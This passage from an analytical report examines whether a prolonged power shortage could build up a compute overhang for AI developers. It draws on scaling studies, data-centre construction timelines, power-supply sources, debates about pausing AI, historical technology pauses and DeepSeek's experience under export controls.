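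Researchers used runs of up to 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to predict that, at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3% of its experts active would be more than seven times as compute-efficient as a dense model. They then trained one with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for any token. It matched a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same text, which implies about a sevenfold gain. The test confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but it doesn't show that the gain keeps growing with compute.

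If the logarithms in the formula are base 10, its coefficients imply a δ of about 0.1, and a 16-fold release would produce a 21-fold step. This is rough, because the same reading gives a gain of about five at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, not seven.

Other estimates for mixture-of-experts models range widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant twofold gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought cites a study that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that adding experts in some cases mainly changes constants rather than exponents, which would amount to a parallel shift. Developers also already use these models, so the method would add to an overhang only if developers made it scale better during the shortage, perhaps by activating a smaller share of the experts.

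Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that earn a reward, is probably more important because it produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, where they could check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles.

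Models with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. Shen and colleagues found the same link between pre-training and faster improvement in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning becomes more valuable with scale, but they don't provide a δ, because they aren't expressed as compute-equivalent gains. Chess puzzles are also very different from the tasks that large language models do. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, since a model must succeed some of the time before it can learn from success, but it considers the evidence inconclusive.

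Reinforcement learning is a better precedent for the overhang argument than the transformer. Epoch AI suggests that training models on human feedback and teaching them to reason would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers had thought of these methods at smaller scales but needed larger models to learn whether they would work. A long power cap could leave other ideas untested in the same way.

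Sparse attention is a weaker candidate. Using published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.8 to 7, but much of it comes from processing very long texts. Developers can train on long texts with a fixed number of chips, so they could get some of that benefit during a shortage.

### Which methods researchers would choose during a shortage

Sanderson and colleagues expect that if hardware stops growing, researchers will concentrate on compute-independent methods and look for ways to make compute-dependent methods work with less compute. Methods that cut the cost of serving customers also become more attractive, although they add nothing to an overhang. Multi-query attention, for example, hardly changed training speed when it first appeared but cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

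Researchers may also overlook methods that scale well if they test only small models. Sparse attention did so badly in the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' models that anyone who tested only that one would have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited compute could therefore keep researchers from discovering scale-dependent methods, as well as from using them. Forethought adds that such methods become easier to spot as compute grows. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

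If both are right, researchers would find many of these methods only after the release, so those methods would contribute to the research burst instead of the initial jump.

However, a large developer may be better able to find such algorithms than these arguments imply. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the biggest past gains needed a great deal of compute, but he also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small only relative to a full training run, and are probably large enough to reveal which methods scale.

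That reply supports the overhang argument, because a capped developer could easily run hundreds of such experiments. Measuring the slopes can take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the LSTM and transformer curves separated clearly. Tian and colleagues correctly predicted the gain of a training run about 30 times larger than the runs they had fitted. By running similar tests at several sizes during the shortage, a developer could identify methods with steeper slopes and have them ready for the new chips.

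Some of those methods would then fail. The Kaplan rule is a well-documented case of a conclusion drawn from small models that proved wrong for large ones. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models used and partly to parameters that Kaplan's team had left out of the count. More generally, Patel and Han write that as models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory and bandwidth run out, and runs become too slow to finish. Much of the research on model design has gone into removing these obstacles one by one. A developer that had not increased the size of its largest run for several years would have to do this work after new capacity arrived, which would delay part of the gain.

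Methods that fail at full scale also make the step smaller. If a developer prepared methods with a combined δ of 0.2 but δ fell to 0.1 at full scale, a 16-fold release of compute would produce a 21-fold step instead of a 28-fold one.

Even if all the methods worked, they would add only modestly to progress. At 12-fold growth a year, the difference between a 16-fold step and a 28-fold step equals less than three months of progress. A new design that improved on the transformer's slope as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's would add about five months. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction includes only one change that large between 2012 and 2023.

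## How quickly new power becomes working compute

The calculations so far assume that all the missing compute arrives at once. A real campus takes months or years to build and then opens one or two buildings at a time, so the electricity, the running chips and the better model can arrive on quite different dates.

### From a request for power to a trained model

A company that wants to run a data centre on grid power first applies to the local utility for a connection. The utility's engineers then study how the new demand would affect the network (an impact study) and what equipment and upgrades the connection needs (a facilities study). In *Speed to Power*, a report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Kahrl and Frick (2026) describe these studies as generally the slowest part of the connection process. They also found little public data on how long connections take. Majkut, Garcia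 and colleagues, in *Large Load Reform*, put the wait for a new data centre at up to seven years in some regions. Power plants also wait to connect. According to Works in Progress, the median wait was 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005.

Developers who generate their own power on site avoid the grid queue but may have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, a large US manufacturer, had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines on order or reserved in mid-2026. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that the company's output was just reaching 20 gigawatts a year, with targets of 24 for 2028 and 30 for 2030. At that pace, GE Vernova would need until about early 2031 to clear its backlog, which fits the 2031 delivery dates Jaffe (2026) reports. Siemens Energy had sold its output until fiscal 2028, and its customers were willing to pay a premium for faster delivery, according to S&P Global.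 Smaller machines may arrive sooner.

The dates for OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, are unusually well documented. The project had a head start because the site already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which could supply the first two of the eight buildings after an expansion in 2024. Contractors began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering racks in June 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building was fully running by late September, 16 months after land clearing began and three months after the first racks arrived.

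Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* give comparable dates for two other campuses. The table lists the power available to computing hardware after each phase, with the increase over the previous phase in brackets.

| | Abilene | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2024 |
| First phase | 103 MW, September 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 | 398 MW, June 2025 |
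| Second phase | 206 MW, December 2025 (+100%) | 490 MW, April 2026 (+105%) | 626 MW, December 2025 (+57%) |
| Third phase | 412 MW, May 2026 (+100%) | 946 MW, June 2026 (+93%) | 910 MW, March 2026 (+45%) |
| Fourth phase | 618 MW, September 2026 (+50%) | | 1,037 MW, October 2026 (+14%) |
| Fifth phase | 824 MW, November 2026 (+33%) | | |

Most of these dates are estimates. When better evidence is missing, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running about 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. The New Carlisle dates rely heavily on such rules, so they cannot be used to confirm that the delay is five months. The Abilene dates are firmer because Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, though it gave no date for the last two.

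At Abilene, the electrical equipment seems to have been ready before the buildings that would use it. In satellite images, a second substation, of 1 gigawatt, looked nearly complete in January 2026, and the on-site gas plant looked complete in March. The campus was then running only 206 megawatts of computing hardware, and it did not reach 824 megawatts until November. Satellite images cannot show whether a substation is live, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it indicates that one large addition of electricity can become several smaller additions of compute, spread over most of a year.

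Phases also tend to run late. An April 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* moves Abilene's third phase from 1 April to late May and its last from July to November. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 gigawatt of total power (including cooling) in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. If total power is about 1.3 times computing power, the usual ratio, the three sites passed 1 gigawatt in roughly March, June and November, two to four months late, even though the projects were already well under way when the forecast appeared.

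The last stage is the training run. The clearest example comes from SpaceXAI, then called xAI, which built its first Colossus data centre largely to train one model, Grok 3. Construction took 122 days, which Epoch AI calls astonishing, compared with a more typical one to two years. The cluster of 100,000 H100s began running in September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 the following February. The company therefore took about five and a half months after the first chips came on to train, refine and test the model, and it doubled the cluster in the meantime.

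If OpenAI used all of Abilene for a single training run as soon as the last phase opened, and took as long as xAI did, the model would appear in about April 2027. That would be 19 months after the first building started running and nearly three years after the land clearing.

The weaker form of Premise 5, in which companies serve more customers or start more experiments, can therefore hold as soon as a building passes its tests. A model trained on the new capacity arrives roughly half a year later.

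### Supplies that arrive in large and small pieces

How suddenly a shortage ends also depends on the source of the new electricity. The entries for reactors and individual generator sizes are general industry figures, and the rest come from the campuses and grid rules discussed here.

| Source of power | Size of each addition | Time to arrive | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines on site | A few megawatts per engine | First building planned about a year after the engine order | One campus |
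| Gas turbines on site | Tens to hundreds of megawatts | Under eight months for Colossus 2's first phase; up to about five years for a large new order | One campus |
| Restarted reactor | Around 800 megawatts | Several years, and few candidates | The whole grid |
| New large reactor | Around 1.1 gigawatts | More than ten years for the latest US units | The whole grid |
| Substation or transmission line | Hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts | Years | One campus, or several |
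| Change in connection rules | Whatever is built and waiting | Months to years | Every eligible site in the region |

On-site gas is the most common way for developers to avoid the queue for a grid connection. At least three of the seven planned US sites of Stargate, the building programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). SpaceXAI chose on-site gas after utilities suggested that a grid supply would take years. It put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates the generating capacity at SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites at about 1.5 gigawatts.

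Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will use engines instead of large turbines. Oracle announced a deal for 2.3 gigawatts of generation in October 2025, and the developer aims to open the first building in the second half of 2026, with most of the capacity likely to follow in 2027, according to Cleanview. Engines suit phased construction because the operator can add a few at a time as each building is ready, so they can end a shortage for one campus gradually.

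Nuclear units add capacity in larger single blocks than any other kind of power plant. Constellation Energy agreed in 2024 to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which can supply about 835 megawatts, and to sell the power to Microsoft. That would be an enormous addition for a single developer, but the reactor would feed into the PJM regional grid, where peak demand is around 160 gigawatts, so it would add only about half a percent of that peak. A contract to buy electricity also doesn't provide the power lines that a new campus may still need.

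A transmission line or a large substation is more likely to release several sites together. If four finished campuses of 500 megawatts each were waiting for the same line, completing it would make 2 gigawatts available at once, about 7% of the power that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. US companies built only 888 miles of the highest-capacity lines (345 kilovolts and above) in 2024, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), while a government study indicated a need for about 5,000 miles a year.

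A rule change could reach even more sites and, in principle, needs no construction. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers. These operators serve nearly two-thirds of US demand. The orders do not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). The operators had until 17 August to respond and could request up to 90 more days (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). Majkut and colleagues compared the operators' existing policies with FERC's criteria and found only six of 30 plausibly sufficient. They expect "a multiyear, piecemeal modernization" of connection practices.

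Faster approval rules for power plants would take even longer to produce electricity. More than 300 gigawatts of generation and storage are waiting to connect to PJM and ERCOT, the main Texas grid, according to Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026). Even if every project were approved tomorrow, developers would need years to build them, and many would not go ahead. FERC has accepted a faster track for power plants in PJM, but it covers a limited number of projects, according to Troutman Energy Report.

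The rule change most likely to end a regional shortage suddenly is what Kahrl and Frick call provisional service, in which a campus connects before the utility has finished upgrading the network and agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. This could help where electricity is short only at peak hours, as well as where a line is unfinished. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across part of the central United States, has proposed a version in which customers would move to an uninterrupted supply within five years. If a region adopted such a rule while several finished campuses sat idle, they could all start up within a few weeks of each other.

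The same rule would make a later release smaller if the region adopted it early in a shortage. Campuses would already be running for most of the year, so the finished upgrades would add only the hours when campuses had been cutting back. On-site gas has a similar effect, since a developer that uses it as a stopgap has less unused hardware when the grid connection arrives.

### A developer can jump while the total rises smoothly

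Suppose twelve developers start with equal compute, and each doubles it on a single day in a different month of the year. Each developer's compute is flat for the other eleven months, but the industry's total grows every month, by about 8% in the first and about 4% in the last. The total doubles over the year without a visible step.

The real industry partly follows this pattern. In Epoch AI's records since 2024, the largest data centre has at different times been a campus used by a different developer, and the size of the largest has risen quickly. Abilene's last phase added the equivalent of about 255,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That phase was between a tenth and a sixth of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025, depending on whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling.

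Leases like the one at Colossus 1 can also sharply increase one developer's compute without changing the total. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 as well, from June 2026, alongside SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor.

Announced completion dates make new capacity seem to arrive more suddenly than it does. Five of the seven Stargate sites, with about 8 gigawatts of total power between them, are projected to be completed in the last quarter of 2028. Their combined power is more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but it will probably come on over two years or more, because the dates are for the last building on each campus. The developer of the Shackelford site has promised its first building for late 2026, and filings for the Milam County site in Texas give October 2026 for the first building there, although a building can be handed over well before its chips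 are running.

Adding power in phases makes each increase in compute much smaller. If a developer running 1 gigawatt receives another gigawatt in five equal phases, and every chip is equally efficient, its compute rises by 20%, then 17%, 14%, 13% and 11%. Switching on the whole gigawatt at once would raise it by 100%. At the 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute used in the earlier examples, the single step equals about 3.3 months of progress, and each phase equals between two and four weeks.

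The table adds a training run, on the assumption that the phases open two months apart and that the largest run always takes four months and gets the same share of the running chips. Run sizes are relative to a four-month run before the release.

| Run begins | Model ready | Run size, five phases | Run size, all switched on together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 4 | 1.3× | 2.0× |
| Month 4 | Month 8 | 1.7× | 2.0× |
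| Month 8 | Month 12 | 2.0× | 2.0× |

If all the new capacity comes online at once, a model trained with twice the compute is ready after four months. If it comes online in phases, that model takes a year, and two intermediate models come first. On the slower of the two time-horizon trends used earlier, the 50% horizon would lengthen by about 40% in a single step without phases, or by about 13%, 14% and 8% over the three successive models with them.

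When its shortage ends, the phased developer's compute returns to ordinary growth. It grows two- to threefold a year, slower than the fourfold yearly growth assumed before the shortage.

Newer chips make the phases larger. If the developer replaced no chips during a two-year shortage, new ones would do about twice as much work per watt as its old ones. The second gigawatt would then triple the developer's compute, and the five successive phases would increase it by 40%, 29%, 22%, 18% and 15%. The first increase is noticeable, equal to about seven weeks of progress, but much smaller than a tripling in one day.

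Very large increases also need more preparation. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. It estimated about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and two to three years for a very large one or its power plant. Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to its estimated completion, within the two-to-three-year range, while Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts in less than 16 months. A 16-fold release, like the one in the earlier example, would require a set of construction projects that started several years in advance and finished together.

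### What shortens the release and what lengthens it

A developer that expects new power can prepare for it. Having chips already in storage saves the half-year or so that a large order takes, and having a finished building saves more. SpaceXAI began Colossus 2 next to an existing building and had the first phase running in under eight months, half the time that Abilene and New Carlisle needed, though its quick gas supply also helped. Epoch AI allows five months between roof and operation, but a developer could do most of that work, such as installing racks and cabling, while waiting for power. Some testing has to wait because the racks need power for it.

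Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers and their buildings costs about $44 billion, and a developer preparing this way would have to hold that much in idle assets for as long as the shortage lasted. Amazon's racks in warehouses are a partial version of this strategy. A developer short of cash would more likely wait for a firm connection date before ordering, so its overhang would be released more slowly.

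A developer could start a large training run weeks or months before the last phase by changing how it assigns its work. The buildings on a campus are not necessarily networked together, so a new one may be unsuitable for a very large run at first. Serving customers needs much less communication between buildings, so the developer could move its customers to the new building on the first day and give the training run an older cluster that its engineers already know. It could also split a run over several sites and use new capacity at whichever site opened first.

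Cooling can delay a phase after the electricity is ready. At Colossus 2, the second phase started operating only when an array of large fans was complete, and Epoch AI added four months to its estimate for the last buildings at New Carlisle because commissioning and the adjacent cooling units were unfinished. Labour is harder to assess because Epoch AI's lead times leave out the time it takes to train enough workers for a major expansion of AI chips. If a rule change released many campuses in one region at the same time, they would compete for the same electricians and technicians, and some would have to wait for contractors.

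Runs at a new scale are also difficult. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for growing in stages even when money is available, because a developer wants to know how well an algorithm scales before committing a much larger cluster to it. If a developer coming out of a long cap spent three months on intermediate runs and repairs before starting a four-month run, it would have its first full-scale model after seven months. Receiving its fleet in phases over the same period would add little delay, because the intermediate runs could use the early phases.

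New power may also go to a different developer than expected, or be split among several. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power, then decided to put that capacity at other sites, and Microsoft has since taken the adjacent 900 megawatts with the same builder. Colossus 2 is divided among three companies. A new substation could therefore bring a gigawatt into a region in one day without raising any single developer's compute by more than a few hundred megawatts.

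## What pauses, export controls and other technologies show about catching up

A developer that regains compute after a shortage may not recover the progress it missed. Its engineers may have skipped stages that larger models depend on, and its investors and staff may have moved elsewhere. Most of the debate about this concerns a deliberate pause in AI development. Other useful comparisons are the few technologies whose development was interrupted and the Chinese developers who have worked for years under US limits on the chips they can buy.

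### Catch-up and resumption

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens after a policy temporarily stops leading developers from enlarging their training runs. In the catch-up model, developers return to AI's underlying progress curve once the policy ends. In the resumption model, progress restarts at the old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind.

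He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but doesn't know where. His simplest reason is that developers learn by doing. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year earlier, though he cannot say how much better. He also points to feedback loops in which better AI earns revenue, attracts investors and researchers, speeds up research and generates user data. A pause weakens these loops, which makes a full catch-up less realistic.

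Most of those loops continue during a power shortage, because customers keep paying and researchers keep working with improving tools. The lack of experience with larger runs is a more serious problem. A developer can enlarge its biggest run by moving chips from other uses, but perhaps only threefold, so it would still lack practice at ten times the old scale.

Stein-Perlman also asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. The answer would show how much a developer can gain from compute alone when its methods are not ready. Unready methods are less of a worry after a power shortage than after a complete pause, since researchers would have had the years of the shortage to improve them.

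The better model for a shortage depends heavily on what builders did during it. If they finished campuses on the old schedule and only a transmission line was missing, compute can return to its old path. If the shortage stopped them from starting projects, compute can only resume growing from its old level. The table applies both cases to the earlier illustrative developer after a two-year shortage in which research slows (β = 1).

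| Effective compute | Just after the release | One year later | Lag behind the old trend one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 144 | 1,728 | |
| Compute returns to its old path | 51 | about 1,360 | 5 weeks |
| Compute resumes growing from its old level | 3.2 | 21 | 1.8 years |

In the last row, the developer is 1.5 years behind at the release, and its lag then grows towards two years. Its algorithms improved during the shortage, but that gain is fixed and matters less as later research adds far more. Most of the difference between catching up and resuming therefore comes from construction rather than research.

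### The debate about pausing AI

People who worry about a pause usually imagine that chips keep improving while AI development stands still. In the version Jeffrey Heninger describes in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Developers can immediately train systems with far more compute than before, so capabilities grow extremely fast until they catch up with the old trend.

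*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post from August 2023, disputes the assumption that other inputs to AI progress would keep growing as usual during a pause. It lists three inputs: hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes software tools and teams of skilled people. A pause would reduce demand for all three, so companies would invest less in chip design and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the delayed work also has to be done in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to use up the overhang as they would have needed without a pause.

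One commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. If Nvidia released three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. Algorithms might also improve 64-fold, for a combined factor of 4,096. If developers also doubled their spending on the largest run each year, the combined factor would be about 32,000.

Others argued that demand for chips would hold up because Nvidia has other customers, people would keep using existing models, and companies would take a few years to cut research they had already committed to. One thought a pause would deter new recruits only if it lasted more than five years and people expected it to continue. Another estimated that a pause covering only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because all other research would continue. The post's author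 answered that chip makers had been cautious even during a boom and would be more cautious if their largest customers bought less.

A power shortage interrupts AI development differently from either kind of pause.

| | Ban on all AI progress | Cap on the largest training runs | Power shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on algorithms | Stops | Continues | Continues, with fewer experiments than planned |
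| Demand for new chips | Falls | Probably falls a little | Persists while buyers expect to get power |
| Income from existing models | Continues if the ban allows their use | Continues | Continues, limited by capacity |
| What ends it | A political decision | A political decision | Construction, site by site |

According to the post, a sharp rise in capabilities would be much less surprising if a pause held back a single input while the rest continued. A power shortage comes close to that condition, so the main objection to expecting an overhang after a pause is weaker here. The objection becomes somewhat stronger in a long shortage, when chip buyers may cancel orders and investors may lose patience.

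The 32,000-fold estimate doesn't apply to a power shortage either. Developers use better algorithms as soon as they have them, so the algorithmic factor of 64 no longer counts, apart from any gains that depend on scale. The hardware factor also shrinks, because it depends on how much work a chip does per watt. Suppose a developer's power would normally have grown 2.3-fold a year, the rate at the largest sites, and a three-year shortage holds it flat. The developer replaces the chips on a quarter of its power each year, and new chips become 40% more efficient each year. If all the missing power then arrives at once with the newest chips, compute rises about 18-fold.

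Even an 18-fold rise would require power to increase twelvefold in a single day. Stein-Perlman lists ways a legal limit could end that suddenly: it might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country pulled ahead. Each would free every developer under that law at once. A power shortage preserves more of the inputs to an overhang than a pause does, but it is less likely to end everywhere at the same time.

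### A model in which pausing software backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, another forum post, models AI capability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has an "overhang", a limited pool of gains that developers have not yet used. In the model, an explosive "takeoff" begins when total capability reaches a fixed level, roughly when AI can do most intellectual work.

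Because that level is fixed, developers who draw less on one pool before takeoff must draw more on another. A pause in software research therefore leaves more software gains unused when takeoff begins. Takeoff is then faster, because AI researchers could exploit those gains faster than any others.

The author tests the same mechanism by making developers in the model use up the spending pool three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The rise is much larger, from 24 to 52, when the model also lets a bigger training cluster run more AI researchers as soon as training ends.

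These speeds are only illustrations. The author chose several parameters arbitrarily, including a hundredfold increase in the rate at which developers use up the pools once takeoff starts. The author spent 33 hours on the post and warns that it could be wrong in important ways. A comparison with Davidson's takeoff model pointed in the same direction, but the author considers this far from enough to confirm the results.

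The model implies that a power shortage would delay takeoff and probably make it slower. A shortage restrains spending on compute while software research continues, so developers would reach takeoff with fewer software gains left to find and a smaller cluster to run AI researchers on. This conclusion could change if the shortage ended during takeoff, because the model assumes that a new supercomputer takes many months to build, whereas a finished campus waiting only for electricity could start much sooner.

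### The search for overhangs in other technologies

Heninger looked for past cases in which a technology paused, then grew rapidly back to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from two sources: 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track cost and production over time, and 21 case studies from AI Impacts' investigation of technological discontinuities. When a graph showed this pattern, he checked whether something external had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the rebound. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

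His answer to the title's question is no. The nearest match was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and the record rose little from then until 1963. The Second World War had moved industry to more urgent work, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years. They did not quite reach the old trend line, and another pause followed.

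Heninger notes that few people had an economic or military reason to build faster cars, so little money went into it. With more at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier and made progress smoother. AI developers have a strong incentive to use whatever power they can get, which suggests that less of an overhang would build up.

Optical cables fit the expected graph better, since progress paused and then quickly returned to trend. But the cause was internal to the technology. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it took longer and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators show a similar pattern, with slow progress on old designs and fast progress on new ones. A rebound in AI capabilities after a power shortage could also have an internal cause, such as several new methods maturing together,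 so its timing alone would not show that the new power was responsible.

The United States began Prohibition in 1920 and fully reversed it in 1933. American industry improved its general methods during those years, and other countries went on making alcohol, so producers might have been able to make it much more cheaply when the ban ended. Heninger found no usable data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost.

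All these comparisons concern a technology that stands still while an input, such as engines, keeps improving. In a power shortage it is the other way round, because AI methods improve while an input is scarce. Heninger's search was not designed to find that pattern, but two cases raised in response to his essay resemble it. The comments appear under the forum copy, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*

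The first comparison is with the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of large warships between the world wars. Several countries greatly improved their aircraft during that time. Ships correspond to compute and aircraft to algorithms. One commenter calculated that the US carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, counting each smaller escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized carrier.

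Heninger found that the available tonnage figures for the example were too unreliable to use, with some apparently wrong by a factor of ten. The size of a navy also depends mostly on the international situation. Another commenter made the same point about carriers, arguing that without the war the United States would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945, even if there had been no treaty.

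The second is nuclear power, which Heninger uses as evidence against overhang. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, but they do not expect costs to drop immediately to where the 1960s trend would have taken them. A reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* called this a "design overhang", because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors and mostly not built them. The reader expects slow growth after deregulation while the industry rebuilds its workforce and factories, then faster growth. AI developers would be better placed after a power shortage, because they would have kept training models and installing replacement chips throughout.

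Heninger suggests why overhangs are rare, though his explanations fit a power shortage less well. He argues that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, scientists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. A power shortage can end without a repeal, although local moratoriums on data centres could be equally hard to remove. He also thinks that a ban drives away investors and talent, which a shortage would do more slowly. Finally, a ban on AI would reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement, whereas unmet demand during a power shortage gives companies a reason to build more generation.

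The failure to find examples is still some evidence against a dramatic rebound. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the graphs contained an external pause, and Heninger doesn't give that number. If only a few did, their failure to rebound is only weak evidence about AI. One reader of the original essay adds that many technologies are limited mainly by research on the technology itself, whereas AI might be limited mainly by compute. In that case AI would be more prone to a rebound than most of the technologies in the database.

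### DeepSeek under export controls

US export controls restrict Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. The best-documented developer working under these controls is DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou. In an interview that Sanderson and colleagues cite, its chief executive said the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. DeepSeek is therefore an example of a developer with capable researchers and too little compute, though it is short of chips rather than electricity.

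DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total as 2.788 million GPU hours. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with the 30.84 million hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with similar or worse performance. Meta used about 11 times as many hours, even though it had better chips.

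The elevenfold difference overstates how much DeepSeek learned because of scarcity. DeepSeek's total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs. The two models also differ in many ways, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters. Sanderson and colleagues consider a sevenfold gain from mixture-of-experts designs the more reliable estimate, and researchers outside China developed such designs years earlier. If the sevenfold figure applies here, everything else accounts for a factor of only about 1.6.

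Some people have doubted the reported GPU hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks them against standard formulas, which predict about 2.5 million for a model of V3's size. The match suggests that the reported number is plausible and that V3 follows the usual relationship between size and compute, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on experiments beforehand.

### What happened as DeepSeek's compute grew

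DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4-Pro, in April 2026, 16 months after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. Multiplying the increases in active parameters and text implies about three times as much pre-training compute. That is growth of a little over twofold a year, about half the industry rate for training runs. The estimate excludes post-training, and DeepSeek could have reached the higher total partly by running its chips for longer.

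The extra compute did not close the gap with American developers. DeepSeek's own report puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated a lag of about eight months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds no evidence that Chinese companies are narrowing the gap and suggests it may be widening. V4-Pro led some American models in competitive programming but trailed them on expert-level questions, according to benchmark scores collected in International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*

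V3 had a similar lag. DeepSeek compared it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had first appeared about half a year earlier. Over these 16 months the company seems to have stayed about the same distance behind, which looks more like the resumption model than catch-up. But the catch-up model predicts a rebound only when a restriction ends, and this one had not ended.

DeepSeek also used its better algorithms immediately instead of saving them for later. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as the earlier V3.2.

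DeepSeek's V4 has a small algorithmic overhang. It stores many of its parameters in a four-bit format, which saves memory but does not speed up the calculations on current chips. Future hardware could in theory make these calculations a third more efficient, but more power for existing chips would not release this gain.

### The next chips

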